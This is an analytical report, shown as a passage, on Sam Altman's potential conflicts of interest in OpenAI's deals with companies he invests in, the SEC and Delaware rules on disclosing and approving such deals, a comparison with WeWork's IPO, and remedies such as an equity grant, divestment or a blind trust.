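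Even without owning shares, a director has a duty to the company, and a founder usually wants it to succeed. Altman therefore had a conflict of loyalties between OpenAI and Merge Labs, which a policy limited to executives' shareholdings would not cover.

### Stripe, Retro Biosciences and Rain AI

Altman's stake in Stripe, the payments company, is the second largest on the court's list, but he owns less than 1% of the company. Even if a contract with OpenAI raised Stripe's value by $1 billion, he would gain less than $10 million.

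Retro Biosciences, a young anti-ageing company, is more like Helion. Altman invested $180 million in it, and by the end of 2025 his stake had grown to $258 million. Wallstreetcn claims that OpenAI formed a partnership with Retro soon after he invested and that OpenAI's reputation pushed up Retro's valuation. It gives no evidence for the effect on valuation, and laboratory progress could also explain the 43% rise. But a partnership with a famous AI company could plausibly help a small drug developer raise money, so it matters who at OpenAI proposed this one and who approved it.

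Rain AI, a chip startup, appears to be an early case. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an online summary of filings in Musk's lawsuit, says that Altman held a significant interest in Rain and that his holding companies owned 15% of Humane, which makes AI devices. Rain is not on the list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, though the list includes Reddit, whose shares Altman had already sold. This suggests that little came of any talks between OpenAI and Rain.

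### Who decides when Altman steps aside

Altman told the jury that he recused himself from all related-party transactions and let the companies' boards decide, according to Lopatto and Field. But directors meet only occasionally, and before they vote, someone has to choose suppliers, compare offers and negotiate prices. For computing power, the obvious person is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Fortune (2025) reported that he was leading the company's infrastructure build-out in November 2025. By then OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to it.

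Brockman has invested in several of the same companies as Altman. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reported his testimony that he held stakes in Cerebras, Helion and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. All three have signed major deals with OpenAI. His roughly 78,000 Cerebras shares were worth about $24 million after their first day of trading. He conceded in court that OpenAI's deal with Cerebras might have made them more valuable, according to The Verge's *We finished with the Microsoft investment pretty quickly*.

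Brockman also has a share of Altman's family office. Altman gave him the share, then worth $10 million, in 2017, according to The American Bazaar. Emails shown at the trial indicate that it was part of Brockman's early pay at OpenAI. Musk, who was still helping to fund the nonprofit, did not hear about the arrangement immediately, but Brockman testified that he and Altman disclosed it that year when Musk asked. If Brockman's share covers the family office's later investments, he may also have had a small interest in Stoke Space.

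Brockman's stake in Altman's family office is a better reason to doubt his independence than his Cerebras shares. The stake was a personal gift or payment from Altman, whose conflicts Brockman might have to police, and it ties part of Brockman's wealth to Altman's success as an investor. The Cerebras shares matter less because Brockman also has a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion, about 3.5% of the company at its spring valuation. If OpenAI overpaid Cerebras by $1 billion, he would gain about $400,000 on his Cerebras shares and lose about $35 million on his OpenAI stake. This gives him a strong financial reason to bargain hard, which Altman lacks.

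OpenAI had other executives, Lightcap, Simo and Turley, handle the Reddit and Sky deals. None is known to have owned shares in the company involved in their deal, but all three ranked below Altman, so they had the same reason to go along with him as the employees who studied the Helion proposal.

The problem may have become more concentrated as Altman gave up other duties. When Simo went on medical leave in April 2026, she named four executives other than Altman to cover for her. Business Today reported that OpenAI said he was concentrating on research, fundraising and securing computing capacity. Most of the disputed cases involve the last two. He had asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was negotiating its investment in OpenAI, and Helion, Cerebras and Stoke offered ways to power, supply or house more computing.

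### Which deals raise a serious question

The table lists the five main cases. A question mark means that the companies' statements and the news reports cited above don't settle the point.

| | Reddit | Stoke Space | Cerebras | Software Applications | Merge Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altman's interest** | 8.7% at listing, partly through funds | Family office holding, size ? | 89,373 shares | Passive stake through a fund, size ? | Co-founder and director, reportedly no equity |
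| **Who began the talks** | Mediation under threat of legal action | Altman | ? | ? | ? |
| **Who negotiated** | Lightcap led, according to OpenAI; Altman took part | Altman; others ? | ? | Turley and Simo | ? |
| **Who approved** | Independent directors | No deal | ? | Transaction and Audit Committees | ? |
| **What OpenAI got** | Live access to posts | Nothing | Computing power and warrants | The company and its staff | Collaboration on AI |
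| **What happened to his stake** | Rose to about $1.4 billion by October 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | ? | $3.2 million at the end of 2025; $27.6 million on 14 May 2026 | OpenAI bought the company; proceeds ? | No reported stake |

The Reddit deal poses the most serious potential conflict of interest among the completed deals. Altman had a very large stake in Reddit and took part in the negotiations, and its share price jumped when the companies announced the deal. OpenAI may still have paid a fair price for data it needed, and its independent directors approved the terms. Checking the price would require comparing the contract with what other AI companies paid Reddit for similar access. Seeing the board's request that Altman join the talks would also show whether the directors limited his role in them.

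The Stoke Space proposal is the closest parallel to the Helion investment that OpenAI turned down. In both cases, Altman wanted OpenAI to put a large sum into a company that was outside its main business and that he or his family already partly owned. OpenAI did not invest in either, so neither case shows that OpenAI's owners lost money. But the Stoke proposal makes it harder to dismiss Helion as a one-off, even if Hydrazine's holding in Stoke turns out to be small.

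There is too little evidence to judge the Retro case. Altman has a large stake in the company, which is still young, so a partnership with OpenAI could matter to him. Rain AI may have been important when OpenAI was smaller, but there is even less evidence about it.

Altman owns so little of Cerebras and Stripe that he would gain only a tiny fraction of any overpayment by OpenAI. Those deals look alarming mainly because the sums are large. OpenAI should still name whoever approved the Cerebras deal, since both its chief executive and its president held Cerebras shares. With Merge Labs, the board needs to watch for divided loyalty more than for private profit.

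OpenAI appears to have handled its purchase of Software Applications better than the other deals. On the day it announced the purchase, it disclosed the fund's investment, who led the deal and which committees approved it. It could disclose the same details for its other deals, along with the size of Altman's stake and any part he played in the talks.

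## What a stock market listing would force into the open

Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, expects a listing to add to the company's credibility because "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you". The state attorneys general also see the IPO papers as the place to disclose Altman's conflicts of interest. They are partly right, since a public S-1 would have to describe OpenAI's agreements with Helion. But the disclosure rules apply to a company's deals rather than to everything its chief executive owns, and several of the disputed cases would probably fall outside them.

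### The SEC's rule on insiders' deals

The main rule is Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K. It covers company deals worth more than $120,000 in which a "related person" has a direct or indirect material interest, according to the eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*. Related persons are the company's directors and executive officers, anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares, and their close relatives. For each deal, the company must name the related person, explain their interest, and give the approximate dollar value of both the deal and that interest.

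An annual report covers deals since the start of the last fiscal year, plus any the company is currently proposing. An S-1 goes back two years further. If OpenAI had published its S-1 in 2026, it would have had to cover deals since the start of 2023. A filing in 2027 will start with 2024, so the delay leaves out 2023, the year the old board fired Altman, except for any deals from that year that were still running later. The agreements with Reddit and Helion date from 2024 and would still be covered.

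A separate part of the rule, Item 404(b), covers the review policy that OpenAI has never published. The company must describe how it reviews insiders' deals, for example which types of deal the policy covers, what standards apply, who applies them, and whether the policy is in writing. It must also identify any reportable deal that was not reviewed or for which it did not follow the policy. The SEC staff's *Item 404 of Regulation S-K* (2007) confirms that a company must describe its policy even if it has no deals to report.

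That would help outsiders, though less than publishing the policy itself would. The rule's examples do not include whether an executive may suggest a supplier or join the negotiations, which is what Altman's critics and defenders disagree about. OpenAI could leave this out and still describe its policy accurately.

### The 10% test

One instruction in Item 404 matters more for Altman than the rest of the rule. It covers an insider whose only connection with another company is owning its shares, sitting on its board, or both. He has no indirect material interest in that company's deals if all related persons together own less than 10% of it, whatever the dollar value of his shares.

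Altman's stake in Helion, at about 31%, is well above the 10% threshold. His $633 million stake in Stripe is about 1% of the company or less, so OpenAI could probably leave its dealings with Stripe out of the S-1. By contrast, if an executive owned 10% of a design firm worth $2 million, his company might have to disclose a $150,000 contract with the firm, even though his stake would be worth only $200,000.

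Using a percentage makes some sense because it shows how much of an overpayment would reach the insider. If OpenAI overpaid Stripe by $10 million, Altman's share would be roughly $100,000, while the same overpayment to Helion would be worth about $3 million to him. A percentage is a worse guide when the insider benefits through a rising share price, since a famous customer can add far more to a company's value than it pays in fees.

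The test is hard for outsiders to apply because it adds together the holdings of all related persons. Altman and funds connected with him held 8.7% of Reddit shortly before it went public in 2024. The exemption could let OpenAI leave out its Reddit deal, the completed deal that raises the most serious questions about Altman, unless other OpenAI directors, executives and large shareholders together held another 1.3% when the deal was made.

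The table applies the rule to the companies in dispute. A question mark means that the size of the stake is not publicly known.

| Company | Known interest | Would the S-1 have to cover OpenAI's dealings with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | Altman owns about 31% | Almost certainly, for the signed power agreements |
| Retro Biosciences | Altman was the main early backer; share ? | Probably, if the partnership was worth more than $120,000 |
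| Software Applications | Fund linked to Altman; share ? | Only if related persons held 10% or more |
| Reddit | 8.7% shortly before its listing | Only if other related persons brought the total to 10% |
| Stripe | Altman owns about 1% or less | Probably not |
| Cerebras | Altman and Brockman each own less than 0.1% | Probably not |
| Merge Labs | Altman is a director, reportedly with no equity | Probably not |
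| Stoke Space | Altman's family office; share ? | No, unless the talks resume |

OpenAI could disclose more than the rule requires, as it did when it announced the Reddit partnership and the purchase of Software Applications. Securities law also forbids a company to leave out facts if doing so would make the rest of its filing misleading. The SEC's staff could press for more disclosure on that ground, particularly about Altman, whose conflicts have already drawn a congressional inquiry.

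### What the S-1 would show about Helion

OpenAI would have to put a figure on its right to buy Helion's power. For deals with periodic payments, the disclosure rule counts "any required or optional payments" towards the amount involved, so OpenAI would have trouble arguing that an option to buy electricity is worth nothing until it is used. Fifty gigawatts supplied continuously for a year is 438 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $22 billion at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour. OpenAI would presumably explain that it may never buy most of that power, and readers would finally learn whether it has promised to buy any.

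The S-1 might still leave out Altman's main benefit. The rule requires disclosure of the value of his interest in the deal "without regard to the amount of profit or loss", which companies often calculate as the insider's percentage of the payments. But Altman's gain so far has come from the rise in Helion's valuation, which the standard disclosure doesn't measure. However, a catch-all clause requires disclosure of any other information about the deal that is material to investors.

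OpenAI could leave a deal out of its disclosures if competitive bidding had set the price. The SEC's staff interpret that exemption narrowly. In one of their examples, a company asked several firms for proposals, compared the terms and chose a firm connected to a director. It still had to disclose the deal, because it had not set specifications or followed the formal procedures of an auction. A deal with Helion would not qualify for the exemption if OpenAI had only compared it informally with other power suppliers.

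### Dealings that would stay hidden

Item 404 covers completed deals and current proposals, so a company normally doesn't have to disclose an abandoned proposal. OpenAI would not have to mention the $500 million investment in Helion that it declined to make, or the talks about taking over Stoke Space. If it had published an S-1 in the autumn of 2025, when the Stoke talks were active, its lawyers would have had to decide whether the talks were far enough along to count as a proposed transaction. The stake held by Altman's husband through the family office would have counted as a related person's interest, since the rule covers spouses. By 2027, a filing would not need to address the talks unless they had resumed.

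The attorneys general asked for rejected deals as well as completed ones, which goes well beyond what the rule requires. There is a good argument for the rule as it stands. Companies consider many deals that come to nothing, and publishing all of them would overwhelm investors with trivial detail and reveal secrets to competitors, even if a few would show how an executive used his position.

The S-1 would also omit Altman's reported request that SoftBank invest in Helion, because OpenAI was not a party to that investment. It would leave out his stakes in the hundreds of companies that have no deal with OpenAI, so investors could not tell from it which future suppliers might present a conflict of interest.

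A listing might also leave Altman's borrowing against his startup shares undisclosed. SEC rules require a company to disclose when its executives have pledged the company's shares as security for a loan, because a forced sale could push down the price. Altman has no OpenAI shares to pledge, so this requirement would not apply to his credit line.

### The related-party figures of June 2026

The largest related-party sums in the news have little to do with Altman. In June 2026, The Information reviewed OpenAI's financial statements and found about $665 billion of purchase commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet as debt. Most of that is for computing power, which OpenAI relies on Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and several joint ventures to supply (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*).

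Wallstreetcn also reported that 45% of OpenAI's total spending in the first quarter of the year went to related parties, as did 72% of its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running its models for customers. Related parties also supplied $758 million of revenue, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Wallstreetcn then went straight on to Altman's holdings and called OpenAI his private cash machine. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) also combined the two subjects in its headline, and a reader could easily mistake the $665 billion for the size of Altman's conflicts.

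Deloitte's *Related-Party Transactions* explains that the SEC's definition of a related party covers large owners as well as executives. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's business after the reorganisation and sells OpenAI vast amounts of computing power, so payments to Microsoft are related-party transactions even if Altman has no interest in them.

Leaked accounts show that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion, or 55%, went to Microsoft, according to *OpenAI's Fast-Growing Revenues Outpaced by Massive Scale of Losses*. SoftBank, another large investor, paid OpenAI $867 million, Quartz (2026) reported, which may explain much of OpenAI's revenue from related parties. Helion, by contrast, had not sold OpenAI any electricity when Altman testified in May.

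Microsoft has a separate conflict of interest because it is both a supplier to OpenAI and a shareholder in it. If OpenAI overpaid Microsoft by $100 million, Microsoft would gain that sum as a supplier and lose about $27 million as a shareholder. Investors should therefore want to know how OpenAI negotiates with Microsoft, but they would not learn from that whether Altman favors companies he partly owns. A public S-1 would make the two problems much easier to tell apart, because it must name the person behind each reported interest.

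### What the stock exchanges would require

A listing would require independent review of related-party deals as well as disclosure. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the audit committee or another independent group of directors must examine these deals in advance and prohibit any it finds "inconsistent with the interests of the company and its shareholders", according to the rule quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Approves NYSE Amendment of Related-Party Transaction Review Requirement*. Nasdaq is more lenient. Posner's *SEC approves Nasdaq rule modification re approval of related-party transactions* explains that the exchange dropped its requirement that the committee approve such deals and now asks only for "appropriate review and oversight".

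The NYSE's rule has the same gaps as the SEC's. In 2021 the exchange briefly applied it to smaller deals, but dropped the change after finding that it disrupted companies' routine business. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes that the rule now follows Item 404, including its $120,000 threshold and exclusions. If OpenAI did not have to disclose a contract with Stripe, the NYSE would not require OpenAI's directors to review it.

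OpenAI's stated policy already goes further than the exchange's rule. Bret Taylor said in 2024 that an independent audit committee reviews every potential conflict involving directors and officers, and he mentioned no 10% threshold. The exchange's rule would still have an advantage because OpenAI could not quietly abandon it.

The choice of exchange could also affect who counts as an independent director. Taylor runs Sierra, which pays to use OpenAI's models. Under NYSE rules, a director is not independent if his company's payments exceed $1 million or 2% of its revenue, whichever is greater. Nasdaq's limit is the greater of $200,000 or 5% of the revenue of the company receiving the money. Suppose Sierra has revenue of $200 million and pays OpenAI $10 million a year. Taylor would fail the NYSE's test, with its limit of $4 million, but pass Nasdaq's, where the limit would be more than $650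 million based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

### Delaware's law on conflicted deals

OpenAI Group is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law already governs its deals with companies in which its officers have an interest. Section 144 of the Delaware Code protects such a deal from a lawsuit over the conflict if directors or shareholders with no interest in it approve it, or if the defendants show that it was fair to the company and its shareholders.

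Approval by directors protects Altman only if they know the material facts, "including any involvement in the initiation, negotiation, or approval" of the deal, and act in good faith and without gross negligence. The law lets a conflicted executive suggest a deal and help negotiate it if the directors know he did so, which is compatible with Altman's narrow definition of recusal. The law would probably protect him if he told the board everything about his part in the Reddit talks, as his testimony implies. If he left out something important, the directors' approval might not be enough, and in that case the defendants would have to show that the deal was fair.

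Delaware adopted this version in March 2025. The old section mainly kept a contract from being void just because an insider had an interest in it, and judges decided case by case when the insider was liable. The new one protects directors and officers who follow a set procedure, according to Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity and Overhauls Rules Governing Conflicted Transactions* (2025). It also applies to earlier deals, except in cases already pending by 17 February 2025, so it covers new claims over OpenAI's 2024 agreements. The state's Supreme Court upheld both the protection and its retroactive application in February 2026, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

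Going public could make Altman's deals harder to challenge. The law presumes that a listed company's director has no interest in a deal if he is not a party to it and the board has found him independent under the exchange's rules. A shareholder would need "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption. Today a shareholder who argued that Taylor or Adam D'Angelo was too close to Altman would not have to overcome it.

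A listing would also let anyone become a shareholder by buying a share, and Delaware shareholders can demand to inspect certain company records if they have a proper purpose. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) narrowed that right but still covers board minutes, papers given to directors for their decisions, and the questionnaires that directors and officers fill in about their independence. Those records might show what Altman declared and when. The shareholder would have to describe the records precisely, and OpenAI could impose confidentiality terms. If the Stoke talks never reached the board, there might be no record of them to inspect.

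### What disclosure did at WeWork

WeWork, the office-rental company, is the best-known example of an S-1 that exposed a chief executive's private dealings. Its parent, The We Company, made the filing public on 14 August 2019. WeWork was renting space in buildings partly owned by its co-founder and chief executive, Adam Neumann. It had paid about $21 million under those leases since 2016 and owed roughly $237 million in future rent. It had also agreed to give a company Neumann partly controlled $5.9 million in equity for the rights to the word "We". Neumann had borrowed about $380 million from banks, with his WeWork shares as security.

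Neumann undid the trademark deal and agreed to give up some of his voting power, but investors were not satisfied. He stepped down as chief executive on 24 September, and the company withdrew the IPO six days later. SoftBank had invested at a valuation of $47 billion that January, but when it rescued WeWork in October, the valuation was about $8 billion. The rescue included a package for Neumann worth up to about $1.7 billion.

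The Wall Street Journal had already reported on Neumann's leases in January, seven months before WeWork's S-1 came out, and the rent was trivial for a company with such a high valuation. But the S-1 gave official figures to people who were about to decide how much to pay for the shares, and they could read about the leases alongside a 2018 loss of $1.9 billion on revenue of $1.8 billion. The losses alone might have sunk the IPO, so it is impossible to say how much the disclosure of Neumann's dealings contributed.

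Like WeWork, OpenAI has spent heavily, including more on research in 2025 than its $13.07 billion of revenue, and journalists have already reported much of what its S-1 would contain about the chief executive. But the filing would have much less to disclose about Altman than WeWork's did about Neumann. Neumann had signed leases with WeWork, the kind of deal that Item 404 covers, and he borrowed against WeWork's own shares. Altman's two most ambitious proposals came to nothing, and his known borrowing is against other companies' shares.

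Altman also has less formal power over OpenAI than Neumann had over WeWork. Neumann's special shares gave him control of the company, so buyers had to worry that nobody could remove him. Altman has no such shares, and the Foundation's board can replace the directors who employ him. But the events of November 2023 showed how hard it is to fire him in practice.

WeWork also needed the IPO far more urgently than OpenAI does. It could get a $6 billion loan only if the IPO went ahead, which gave investors great power over Neumann. OpenAI had about $50 billion in assets at the end of 2025, roughly half in cash. It has found private money harder to raise since then, but it would have more time than WeWork did to wait or negotiate if stock market investors objected to Altman's dealings.

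### What outsiders can see while the IPO waits

SEC staff have privately reviewed draft registration documents for companies of every size since 2017, according to the agency's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). They send questions about the draft, and the company revises it. Under the staff's policy, OpenAI must publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Readers could then compare the versions and see what OpenAI added about Altman during the review.

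Until then, the postponement lets OpenAI keep all of this private. A journalist could request the draft under the Freedom of Information Act. Small companies' drafts are automatically exempt from such requests, but OpenAI has far too much revenue to qualify, so it would have to ask for confidential treatment. OpenAI would probably get it, since the draft contains commercial secrets.

The rules may also weaken before OpenAI lists. On 19 May 2026, a week after the attorneys general sent their letter, the SEC proposed to relax disclosure for newly public companies. For at least five years after an IPO, companies of any size could omit the Item 404(b) description of their policy for reviewing related-party deals, though they would still have to report the deals. The proposal's worked examples use effective dates of January or August 2027, around the time OpenAI might list. If OpenAI used the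 exemption, its S-1 could describe the Helion agreements without explaining how the board reviews such deals.

The SEC argues that lighter rules would persuade more companies to go public, and that investors learn more from a public company with reduced disclosure than from a private one. That argument is reasonable for small firms, for which compliance costs are a heavy burden, but much less convincing for a company seeking a valuation of over $1 trillion. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) made a similar objection in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Their coalition of more than 50 organisations wants the SEC to pause OpenAI's IPO or attach conditions to it until the company fully discloses its governance risks.

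Outsiders can already read one official document every year, the charity's tax return, Form 990. In it, the charity reports the pay of its directors and officers, including Altman, and says whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy and how it enforces it. An attachment, Schedule L, covers loans, grants and business deals between the charity and its insiders. Schedule L is of little use for judging Altman's investments, because OpenAI buys power and chips through its business, a taxable company separate from the charity.

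Even if the charity had signed the Helion agreements itself, they might not appear on its return. Schedule L counts a company as an insider only if the charity's insiders and their families control more than 35% of it, a much higher threshold than the SEC's 10%. Altman's 31% of Helion is just below that, though other insiders' shares could bring the total above 35%. Any disclosure could also come late, because with the usual extension a charity can file its return for 2025 as late as mid-November 2026.

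The S-1 would therefore still be a large improvement, especially for Helion. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, the S-1 could appear within months. The SEC also publishes its staff's letters to the company, which would show whether the staff had asked about Altman's investments. But it normally waits at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, and by then the first public shareholders would already have bought their shares.

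## Shares in OpenAI, divestment or a new chief executive

A public S-1 would disclose some of Altman's conflicts of interest to investors, but it would not change what he stands to gain from them. A third view of the dispute is that the problem is less Altman's conduct than a pay arrangement that lets him get rich from almost any company he backs except OpenAI. Venture capitalists were making this argument in 2024, well before he proposed the $500 million investment in Helion.

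### The case for paying him in shares

Investors usually want a founder to own a good part of the company, so that he loses money when they do. In *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024), Andy Harrison, who runs the venture firm S32, said that investors would typically worry about a chief executive whose interests were not aligned with theirs. Another investor, Karthee Madasamy, said that a founder in Altman's position would normally still have 7% or more. Mark Zuckerberg owned 28.2% of Facebook when it filed to go public. A pay consultant put the median stake at around 6.5% for male founders who had raised more than $90 million.

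Public companies' boards usually limit the stakes that top executives can hold in outside ventures, as Jin and Clark noted, and pay them largely in shares. Both practices encourage executives to put their own company's interests first. OpenAI has applied neither to Altman, although it pays its other employees generously in stock. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reported that this was the highest average of any tech startup in history.

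This view can explain the disputed deals without assuming bad faith. Altman has backed a fusion company for more than ten years, so he probably believes in fusion and may sincerely think that OpenAI should too. If much of his wealth were in OpenAI, he would have more reason to question that enthusiasm before spending the company's money on fusion.

But owning shares in their own company has not kept other executives from similar conflicts of interest. Greg Brockman has nearly $30 billion of OpenAI stock and still holds stakes in Helion and Cerebras. Adam Neumann had enough shares to control WeWork, which rented space in buildings he partly owned. Limiting a chief executive's outside stakes may therefore matter more than paying them in shares.

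### Why Altman took none

Altman originally said he had taken no shares because OpenAI needed a majority of directors with no stake in the company, according to *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman* (Hu, 2024). The founders thought they were building a dangerous technology and did not want money to sway decisions about it. If safety and profit ever conflicted, most of the directors would have nothing to gain from the profit.

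Altman's choice not to take a stake in OpenAI kept the company within its own rule that only a minority of directors could have a financial interest in it. The board that fired him in November 2023 had six members, and two of them, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had stakes. If Altman had also had one, half of the directors would have had a financial interest.

That reason is much weaker now. Altman is the only executive among the directors OpenAI lists for its Foundation, so he could own shares while a large majority of the board owned none. The wider worry about money and safety remains.

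Altman has also given more personal reasons for not taking equity. At a conference in June 2023, he said that he had "enough money" and got other "selfish benefit" from the job, including influence and an interesting life (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*). He also said he had wondered about taking a single share so that he would never have to answer the question again. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator and Altman's mentor, had offered The New York Times two explanations that March, that Altman probably had enough money and that "he likes power".

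### "This big trust-destroying thing"

In an interview that Vanity Fair recorded on 11 September 2026 and published on 5 October, Altman called his decision not to take shares a mistake and said it had become "this big trust-destroying thing to not have equity", Dina reported. He said there was no more "stuff" he wanted to buy, but that most people do not think about the world that way, and he wished he had just taken the stock. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true", then said he wanted to do interesting, important work and leave a mark.

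People who work with a chief executive can usually assume that he wants the share price to rise, whatever else he wants, but Altman's colleagues had to guess at his motives. During early negotiations over OpenAI's future, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that they did not trust his judgments in the process and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how AGI affected his political goals. Musk's lawyer showed the message in court, according to The Mendocino Voice, and Altman testified that he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

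Still, Altman conceded little to the critics of his investments when he expressed regret. He was talking about how his lack of OpenAI shares looks to other people, while the critics object to his stakes in other companies. A normal founder's stake in OpenAI would have made his motives easier to understand, but if he had also kept a third of Helion, he would still have had a conflict of interest whenever the two companies did business.

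### The equity talks of 2024

On 25 September 2024, Reuters reported that Altman would receive equity in OpenAI for the first time under a plan to restructure the company. Other reports put the stake at 7%, or $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking. Bret Taylor said the next day that the board had talked about whether equity for Altman would be "beneficial to the company and our mission", but had not discussed figures or made a decision.

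Altman denied at a staff meeting that he was about to receive a giant stake, and called the 7% figure "ludicrous". Fortune (2024) reported that he and Sarah Friar, the finance chief, also told employees that investors were concerned about his having no equity. A source told Goldman and colleagues that the investors were "pushing hard" and that Altman was resisting, having argued that people who did not understand his motives should not invest. That account may flatter him, since the source was describing what he had told his own staff, but later events are consistent with it.

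OpenAI confirmed at its reorganisation in October 2025 that Altman would not get a stake (Sophia, 2025, *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake*), and it has announced no grant since. The board has not said that it has returned to the question since he began to regret his choice.

The delay has made any grant much harder to defend in public. A 7% stake, which people found startling in 2024, would now be worth nearly $60 billion, about 15 times Forbes's May 2026 estimate of Altman's fortune.

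### What a grant of 1% would change

If OpenAI gave Altman 1% of a company worth $850 billion, his shares would be worth $8.5 billion. That is nearly twice the value of his Helion stake, which is worth about $4.6 billion at the price investors paid in June. OpenAI would become his largest holding, and it would be natural to expect him to put its interests first.

In a deal between OpenAI and Helion, however, the percentage of each company that Altman owns matters more than the total value of his shares. He would own 1% of OpenAI and about 30% of Helion. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, and each company's value changed by that amount, he would gain $30 million on his Helion shares and lose $1 million on his OpenAI shares. He would profit from a deal that lost OpenAI money whenever his share of Helion's gain was larger than his share of OpenAI's loss.

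The table applies this to stakes of different sizes. Its last column shows how much a deal that added $1 billion to Helion's value would have to cost OpenAI before Altman lost money on it.

| Altman's stake in OpenAI | Value at $850 billion | His net gain if OpenAI overpays Helion by $100 million | OpenAI's loss at which he breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $30 million | He never loses |
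| 1% | $8.5 billion | $29 million | $30 billion |
| 7% | $59.5 billion | $23 million | $4.3 billion |
| 30% | $255 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |

A 1% grant would therefore do almost nothing to discourage an overpayment to Helion. Even a 7% grant would leave Altman with most of the gain from an overpayment. A 1% grant would also have made little difference to his incentives in the investment he proposed. If OpenAI had invested $500 million and lost all of it, a 1% stake would have cost him $5 million, compared with a paper gain of about $9 billion.

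A grant would do more to deter deals that might cause a scandal. If news of a sweetheart contract cut OpenAI's value by 5%, Altman would lose $425 million on a 1% stake, more than the $300 million he would make from a $1 billion rise in Helion's value. The grant would also give him a stronger reason to spend his time on OpenAI. A 10% rise in its value would make him $850 million richer, compared with about $460 million for the same rise at Helion.

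OpenAI's other owners would bear the cost of the $8.5 billion in new shares, which is 17 times what OpenAI would have lost if the Helion investment had failed completely. The Foundation's part would be about $2.2 billion, based on the 26% it held after the reorganisation. The grant is therefore a poor way to protect OpenAI from Helion, though it could still pay for itself if it made Altman a better chief executive and that raised OpenAI's value by 1%.

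### Shares and the mission

A large grant would also give Altman a new conflict of interest between his own wealth and the nonprofit's mission. He told Vanity Fair that OpenAI would put the mission first after it went public, and that it was ready to grow more slowly than it could. Asked what would happen if the share price dropped because the company missed its profit targets, he said, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." That is easier to say while he owns almost none of the shares. If OpenAI held back a product on safety grounds and lost 10% of its value, Altman would lose $850 million on a 1% stake and nearly $6 billion on a 7% stake.

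When Altman postponed the IPO, for example, he cited safety. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) took the concern seriously but wondered whether people found it easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present problems. If Altman had owned billions of dollars of OpenAI shares, she and others could also have asked whether he was waiting for a better price.

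Tracy Barba, who studies the ethics of venture capital at Santa Clara University, objected more broadly during the 2024 talks. She told Goldman and colleagues that investors and company leaders might begin to put financial returns ahead of AI's long-term effects on society, an outcome OpenAI's founders had set up the nonprofit to prevent.

The objection would be stronger if money were not already so important at OpenAI. Thousands of its employees own stock, and Brockman's stake is as large as some countries' annual budgets. Even the Foundation gains from a higher price, and it will receive additional shares if the business reaches a valuation milestone, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Altman's lack of shares is a small safeguard by comparison, although it matters more than any other employee's would because he runs the company.

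Altman's outside investments weaken the safeguard further. He gave up OpenAI shares so that money would not influence his judgment about AI, then put much of his fortune into Helion, whose prospects depend on AI. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* that the company's June funding round reflected surging demand for electricity from AI data centers. If OpenAI and its rivals slowed down for the sake of safety, that demand would probably grow more slowly, and Helion, his largest holding, might lose value. So he already has a financial reason to want AI to expand quickly.

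### Selling, a blind trust and other remedies

The other proposals deal with Altman's outside holdings or his part in OpenAI's decisions about them, and they vary widely in how much of the conflict of interest they would remove.

| Remedy | What it would remove | What it would cost | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of OpenAI shares | His indifference to OpenAI's share price | $8.5 billion for each 1%, at the other owners' expense | His outside stakes, and a new conflict with the mission |
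| Selling the stakes | His financial interest in the companies sold | Tax, a probable discount and his future gains | Personal loyalties and any stakes he kept |
| Blind trust | His control over the shares | A trustee's fees | His knowledge of what he owns |
| Ban on new investments | Some future conflicts | Opportunities for Altman and money for startups | Everything he already owns |
| Independent negotiation from first contact | Most of his influence over who gets a contract and at what price | His expertise, and some time | His financial interest, and his authority over the staff |
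| Publishing the policy | Doubt about what the rules are | Almost nothing | The conflicts themselves |

Selling is the most complete remedy. Altman sold his Reddit shares, so he no longer gains when OpenAI pays Reddit. But Reddit is a public company, and his stake in Helion would be harder to sell. Helion has raised about $1.5 billion from all its investors since 2013, by Mathur's figures, and Altman's stake is worth three times that on paper. It would be difficult to find buyers for all of it, and they would want to know why the company's best-known backer was leaving. They might insist on a large discount. Altman would also have to repay or renegotiate any loans secured on the shares.

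The choice of buyer would matter too. Thrive Capital and SoftBank both invest in OpenAI, so if either bought Altman's shares at a generous price, OpenAI's other owners could reasonably wonder whether he would favor that firm in return. An auction run by an independent bank would reduce that worry.

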